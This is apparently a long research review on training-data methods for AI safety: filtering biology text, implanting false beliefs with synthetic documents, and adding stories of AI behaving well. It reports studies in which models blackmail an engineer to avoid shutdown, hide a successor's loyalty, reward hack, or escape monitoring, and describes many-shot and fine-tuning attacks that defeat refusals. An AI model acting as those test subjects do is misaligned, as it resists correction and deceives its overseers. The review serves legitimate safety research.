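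In O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the false papers seemed to slow the fine-tuning attacks slightly. They didn't help against any other attack, and sometimes they made the model easier to attack. They often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, when they were meant to lower them.

False papers shouldn't teach true facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models got better at taking the test instead. Text full of biological vocabulary may have helped the models spot which option sounded right. The researchers also suspect that the rewrites were too inconsistent to teach a coherent false belief. Claude altered each paper separately, so two papers might give the same virus different false properties.

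The instructions for the subtle version may have added to the problem by telling Claude to replace the names of organisms, genes and proteins, and sometimes to invent words. In the example Claude received, *Bacillus anthracis* became "Bacillus anthraxy". A false statement about an invented bacterium may not compete with true statements about the real one, just as ordinary text doesn't compete with a backdoor whose trigger is an invented phrase.

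The filtered models already scored near chance, so the test also left little room for improvement. It couldn't distinguish a model that knows nothing from one that would confidently give a false recipe, though the false recipe would waste more of an attacker's time. In a separate experiment that came closer to measuring this, O'Brien and colleagues trained two small models to comply with harmful requests incompetently and had another model judge whether the answers would work. The training was largely ineffective. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes the models trained on both kinds of false paper, so others can test them in other ways.

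### One false story, told 40,000 times

False documents had worked in a smaller experiment at Anthropic a few months earlier. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, wanted models to believe chosen falsehoods, and counted a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaved as though the claim were true. Their method has four steps:

1. They write a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, with background and consequences.
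2. A language model lists the key facts, then suggests kinds of documents that might mention them, such as news reports or textbooks.
3. The model writes many different documents of each kind, and revises them to agree with the description.
4. They fine-tune the target model on the documents, usually about 40,000 of them, as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues used this method to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, false information about four subjects: making ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail, and breaking into a high-security laboratory. The model still refused when asked directly. When they got past its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of an assistant complying, it almost always gave the false information, such as a Molotov cocktail recipe with orange juice, baking soda and mint.

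The false documents slightly weakened the models' refusals. A different automated attack, which had failed against the original model, got the altered ones to answer, although they gave false information every time. The score on a standard test of resistance to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90, so refusals were weaker even on subjects where the model's knowledge was still true.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

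| | Wang and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False material | Usually about 40,000 documents that agree with one another | One altered copy of each of 24,453 papers |
| Range | Four narrow subjects | A whole field of biology |
| Model beforehand | Already knew the subject | Had never read most of the true documents |
| Test | What it said when tricked into answering | Biology questions, before and after attacks |

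Consistency probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this by accident. A bug kept the description of the false world from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. Training on those drafts implanted the claims much less effectively than training on the revised ones. After they fixed the bug, revision made only a modest difference.

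Wang and colleagues also gave their method an easier test by not fine-tuning the altered models on true documents about the four subjects, the attack that defeats most other safeguards. The models had learned the true facts in pretraining, and earlier research suggests that such knowledge often survives in the weights. Filtering those facts out of the pretraining data leaves much less for an attacker to recover.

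### How far can false beliefs go?

A model can retain plausible false beliefs even when they are challenged. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model kept most of them when told that it had just learned something false, and when another model argued against them for four turns. Sometimes it tried to persuade the other model that the claims were true. But beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that rule in physics problems, yet could recognise the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that made it.

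Teaching a model false facts is difficult in dangerous science because a false claim about a chemical reaction has to fit everything else the model knows about chemistry, and developers would want to mislead the models that know the most chemistry. Wang and colleagues found no sign that more capable models believed the false claims less, but the best model they tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far behind the frontier.

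A false account of a whole field would also have to be consistent. For example, falsifying 1,000 facts with 40,000 documents per fact and 500 tokens per document would take 20 billion tokens, which O'Brien and colleagues could have fitted into their last phase of training. But the 1,000 false stories would have to agree with one another wherever the facts are connected, and with all the true biology the developer wants to keep. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that false documents at scale would need careful design, and none of this later work has repeated their test with a consistent false account of a whole field.

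### Filtering single words

Other researchers have made filtering more precise. Dangerous sentences often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn from them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from scraps of it in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one method, the training program ignored the model's predictions for those tokens, and in the other it also replaced the tokens with a blank marker.

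At the largest size, removing medical tokens left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened as the models grew, which is encouraging because developers would need to use the method on much larger models.

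Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This was despite a worry that a model that has no knowledge of a subject might not recognise which questions to refuse.

Fine-tuning can still restore much of what filtering removes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make this harder by training models away from a subject as well as filtering it out. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents and shifted the model's numbers in the direction that made those documents harder to predict. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model to the level of an unfiltered one:

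| Model size (parameters) | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter and training away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, recovery took 20 times as many tokens after training away as after filtering alone, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, about as much text as 16 long novels. This is far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicts medical prose, which it can improve by picking up the vocabulary and style of the papers. O'Brien and colleagues asked a larger model specialised questions.

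Glarou and Jaggi also found that training away worked better than versions that trained the model toward a replacement prediction, such as equal probability for every word or the predictions of a weaker model. None of these versions taught the model a false fact, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a replacement answer isn't necessary and may not help.

### Text that arrives with the question

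Filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of scientific papers, each hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had read the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking resisted even with the abstract, but no safeguard held once the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

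O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right page could read it without a model's help. This argument is fair for a model that only repeats a passage, but less reassuring for current agents, which can search for many papers, combine them and explain the parts a beginner wouldn't follow.

False beliefs might hold up better than ignorance when a model is given the true information, and this is probably the best argument for them. When Wang and colleagues put a true account into the instructions of models trained on a false one, the models switched to the truth in multiple-choice questions that offered both, but their answers to open-ended questions mostly still followed the falsehood. A misinformed model may go on trusting what it learned over the text it receives, whereas an ignorant one has no conflicting belief. Wang and colleagues didn't run this test on the dangerous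 subjects, and they list access to tools among the open questions.

### People who need the true answer

A model that keeps repeating false virology even when given a correct paper would also be useless to a vaccine researcher. WMDP-Bio includes topics that most people ask about for good reasons, such as the viruses doctors use to deliver gene therapy and how flu viruses adapt to mammals.

Filtered models also give wrong answers. On common health questions, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models gave answers that were ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. But the answers were also four times less coherent and relevant, which gave readers some chance of noticing the errors. Slocum and colleagues' models defended their false claims fluently with invented supporting details. A hospital that built a tool on such a model might not discover the errors until they harmed a patient.

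False beliefs can also spread to related subjects. Slocum and colleagues found that a model taught a false oven temperature for cakes used it when writing software for a smart oven, and that a model taught false laws of gravity changed its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The researchers wanted this, because a belief that never affects anything else is shallow, but it is a hazard for a developer who wants false toxicology and sound medicine in the same model. Wang and colleagues saw no drop in college chemistry scores after teaching false recipes for ricin and methamphetamine, which is mildly reassuring. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a model with 3 billion parameters changed beliefs that should have stayed the same, while one with 8 billion mostly kept them.

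Developers could reduce the harm by disclosing that they taught the model false facts. Wang and colleagues urge caution about using the method outside research, and recommend that anyone who does so tell both the public and the model. They also worry that if models learn that people routinely plant false beliefs in them, they may stop trusting people who are telling the truth. But public disclosure warns attackers as well as doctors, and both can check the model's answers against a textbook or another company's model.

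Missing facts are easier to supply to legitimate users than false ones are to correct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own filtered model could connect it to a database of the missing biology for trusted users only. A vaccine researcher could then get a correct answer because the model can use text it receives, though this ability is a weakness in a downloaded copy.

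## Can a flood of good examples outweigh bad ones?

Removing biology from the training text limits what a model knows, but developers also care about how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people or resists shutdown. The web has many stories, news articles and research papers in which AI does these things, and some researchers worry that models learn to misbehave from them. One proposed remedy is to add many examples of AI behaving well. In the most thorough published test, this improved a small model's answers far more than removing the bad examples did. Results with larger models have been mixed.

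### Learning a role from stories

Suppose a language model is given a text about an AI assistant that discovers its engineers plan to replace it. The model has to predict what the assistant does next, and in many of the stories it was trained on, the AI lies or fights back. The model may learn to behave the same way, a possibility researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, who studies it at Google DeepMind, told the news site Transformer that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

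Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives some early evidence that a model can adopt behavior described in its training data. Researchers fine-tuned a model on sentences stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. Anthropic also reported that, during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own experiments, probably because its training data included published transcripts of them.

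In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid shutdown. In a similar test about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They concluded that fine-tuning had taught the model how Claude behaves in conversation, and that in unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had read about AIs in general.

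A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article objected that fictional AIs resist shutdown because a machine can't achieve its goals once it is off. If so, a capable enough model could work out the strategy without reading a story, and neither removing the stories nor outnumbering them would help for long. Experiments on small models can't settle this, because those models are too weak to plan that way.

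### Five thousand novels and forty thousand stories

Aaron Silverbook, who runs a project called Hyperstition, proposed outnumbering stories in which AI misbehaves with stories in which it behaves well. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that a typical training set contains about a trillion words, of which perhaps a billion are fiction about AI. He estimated that the AI misbehaves in 70% of that fiction, which leaves 700 million words of bad examples and 300 million of good ones. A language model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so he thought that about $7,000 would double the good examples. By the same estimates, it would take 4,000 novels, at a cost of about $9,300, to match the bad examples.

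He received a $5,000 grant, although he had warned in his proposal that "any alignment strategy which hinges on the internet being nice is already doomed".

The project produced 5,000 novels. In his first progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook explains that models are bad at knowing when a story should end, so he gave them existing plots to follow. Chatbots summarised about 2,000 popular out-of-copyright books, and the other plots came from a collection of summaries. In one novel, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion that doesn't turn evil.

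The novels contain about 880 million tokens, or roughly 660 million words. Silverbook guessed that this was enough for the good stories to outweigh the bad ones. But a novel on a website affects a model only if a developer collects and keeps it, so he also gave the novels to researchers. Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, trained models on them.

His next set of stories followed Turner's idea of avoiding the existing stories about AI instead of outweighing them. The project generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, set in places such as ancient Egypt and Elizabethan England, about angelic beings who are always good to people. The beings' name was a new token that appeared nowhere else, so no bad stories used it, just as no clean text contains an invented backdoor trigger. A developer could train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings.

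Geodesic's results with fiction were disappointing (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Pretraining*). A model trained on the angel stories chose bad actions less often than an ordinary model when it was addressed as one of the beings. However, Geodesic had also filtered text about AI out of that model's training data, which may explain some of the improvement. Both kinds of fiction did much worse than short, article-like documents about what an AI does in a dangerous situation.

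In his second report, *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook wrote that he had become "a bit more pessimistic about alignment fiction". He suspected that his stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well. Most of a novel's words go on plot and scenery, and in these stories the virtuous character often wasn't the main one. He also saw a problem with telling a model that it is an angel, even if it worked, because it misleads the model about what it is.

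### The test by Tice and colleagues

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- One read the ordinary text.
- One read text from which a word filter had removed nearly everything about AI, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the web text.
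- One read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI does something bad.
- One read the ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic documents in which an AI does something good.

The models answered 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model designs its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or to the model's own goals while hiding this from the people who check it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

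Other models wrote the synthetic documents, basing them only on the questions from articles. For each of these questions, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the right choice, and about as many in which it makes the wrong one. The documents took the form of research papers, news stories, lectures and film summaries.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the results after Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models in the same way on ordinary conversations, including safety examples, and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

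| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples worked much better than the filter, including on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model was trained on almost no text about what an AI might do in such a situation. The good examples often described an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it chooses the other one. After fine-tuning, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, and filtering as well reduced this only to 7%.

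Bad examples spread throughout training did surprisingly little lasting harm. After fine-tuning, the model that had read them chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. But when Tice and colleagues added bad examples only near the end of training, the model chose the misaligned action 42% or 43% of the time after fine-tuning, so the timing mattered.

Good examples also worked when they came late. In one version, Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens after midtraining, half of them good examples and half ordinary text. The misaligned share fell to 0.9% before fine-tuning and was again 9% afterwards. This version used only a tenth as many good examples, which were less than 0.1% of all the text the model had been trained on. The good examples therefore didn't need to outnumber the bad ones in the whole training set. But they made up half of the text added at the end,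 and that high share may have mattered a great deal.

The loss of ability was small but noticeable. The average score across seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when the good examples were present throughout training, and to 47% when they came late. Scores fell most, by 11 points each, on easy science questions and common-sense reasoning about physical objects. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so some of the difference may be chance.

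### Were the examples too close to the test?

The model read 2,800 sample answers to every test question, so its improvement may partly reflect preparation for the test. The textbook questions guard against this to some extent, because the synthetic documents didn't cover them. But a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, and both cover the standard worries about AI, such as deception and seeking power. The novels, which mostly covered other situations, worked poorly, which also suggests that similarity to the test explains part of the success.

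The right answer was usually obvious too. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to imitate a misaligned AI. The questions therefore measure which kind of AI a small model imitates by default. They don't show what a model would do in the middle of a long task where nobody has listed the options.

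Tice and colleagues tested in two ways whether the effect lasted. Training on another 728 million tokens of quiz questions and programming left the models about as aligned as before. But when they fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four became broadly misaligned. None was consistently more resistant than the others, so the good examples did not protect against learning bad behaviour later.

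### Larger models and harder tests

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI repeated the experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training.

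On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

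The researchers suggest that training on documents about misalignment of either kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily. This would also explain why Tice and colleagues' bad examples did so little harm. But the OpenAI team used about 340 million tokens of documents, far fewer than the 5.5 billion that Tice and colleagues' main model was trained on, and acknowledge that this may have been too few.

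Anthropic had better results with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on texts about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. With a large, well-made set of both, the rate of blackmail in their fictional test fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training by trial and error.

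The stories described why the characters acted as they did, including their thoughts and feelings. Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that these reasons mattered. Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI simply declined to do wrong cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while training on transcripts in which the AI also explained its values cut the rate to about 3%.

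The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic's researchers followed the documents with training in harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Anthropic also tried many versions of its documents, while OpenAI tested one set that somebody else had written for a smaller model. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its method works, but Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that it would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

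How long the effect lasts also varies. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that link good AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers. The comparison is uneven because the documents contained 27 times as much text on the subject. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated fine-tuning.

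### Toxic text that made models easier to fix

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving bad examples in the training data could be useful. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, with the posts making up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

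One method was steering, which needs no further training. Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes toxic text from other text, and push the numbers away from that pattern while the model writes. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100, when they continued prompts that were often offensive.

| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
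|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39 | 38 |
| Fine-tuning on better and worse answers | 39 | 27 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model, though the gain from example answers was tiny. Li and colleagues argue that a model needs a fair amount of toxic text in its training data to form a distinct pattern for it. Similarly, someone who learned English without ever hearing an insult would find it hard to avoid insulting people by accident. In the clean model, the pattern for toxic text was mixed up with patterns for other things, so pushing against it reduced toxicity less and did more damage.

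Steering helped most at a share of 10%, and above that the steered models became more toxic again. The best share might be quite different for a larger model.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues used a language model to rewrite harmful passages so that they explained the risks and kept the useful information. The resulting dataset contained more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. Like Li and colleagues, they found that models trained without the harmful text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models trained on it.

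Explanations in training documents don't always carry over to a model's behaviour. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, wrote documents in which an AI misbehaves only in a special research mode, with notes explaining that it behaves well everywhere else. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters on these documents, then fine-tuned it on risky advice while telling it that it was in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave misaligned answers on broad tests 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. But the method didn't work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. An ordinary inoculation prompt, which asks for the bad behaviour during training, did better overall and needed no documents.

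### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering biology text from training data made models durably ignorant of the filtered material, while filtering toxic text sometimes made models harder to keep safe. O'Brien and colleagues, who studied biology filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, suggest that this is because a model's knowledge and its propensity to behave in certain ways depend on different kinds of text.

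Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents. A model that has never read about a particular laboratory experiment can't easily guess its result, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A model can pick up a propensity such as rudeness from traces in almost any kind of writing, because it needs no precise facts. Removing the worst examples leaves the model able to be rude but less able to recognise rudeness. On this hypothesis, developers should filter out dangerous facts and add examples to shape behaviour.

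The best support comes from comparing *Deep Ignorance* with the later experiment by Tice and colleagues. Both used models of the same size, and the unfiltered model in the later experiment began as a copy of the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

In the biology study, filtering lowered the models' scores, and adding false papers brought no clear further benefit. In the later study, good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did.

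The comparison is imperfect, partly because the false biology papers contradicted one another, while the good examples were consistent and closely matched to the test. Anthropic's consistent false documents did change what a model said about ricin and Molotov cocktails, so better documents might improve the result for knowledge. Filtering also reduced misaligned choices by about a third, so the hypothesis has to allow for some effect of filtering on behaviour. The filtered biology models resisted fine-tuning attacks unusually well, while the good examples gave no protection against fine-tuning on bad advice.

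*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that added documents always shape behaviour. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking, or gaming the test it is scored on, is compatible with being a good AI. The model held this belief even when another party argued against it, but the belief didn't prevent the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to reward hack. An inoculation prompt with much the same message prevented most of that misalignment.

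Several results would count strongly against the hypothesis. If larger models could work out the missing biology from the rest of science, filtering would no longer be a good way to control knowledge. If a large model that had read no toxic text were harder to provoke into producing it after safety training than one that had, the case for keeping bad examples, which so far rests mostly on small models, would fail. If good examples made no difference to what capable agents do on long tasks, even with safety training afterwards, they would be a poor way to control behaviour. OpenAI's experiment suggests they make no difference, while Anthropic's suggests they do. Training the same large model separately on each company's documents, with the same later training and tests, would show whether the documents or the later training caused the difference.

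Some bad behaviour depends on what a model knows as well as what it is inclined to do. A model trying to escape monitoring is more likely to succeed if it knows how the monitoring works. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that if discussions of security measures were filtered out, a model would have to work out for itself how to defeat them, making it more likely to make a mistake and get caught. Tice and colleagues also think filtering may be needed for text such as detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning. They suggest combining filtering with good examples and rewritten versions of the bad ones.
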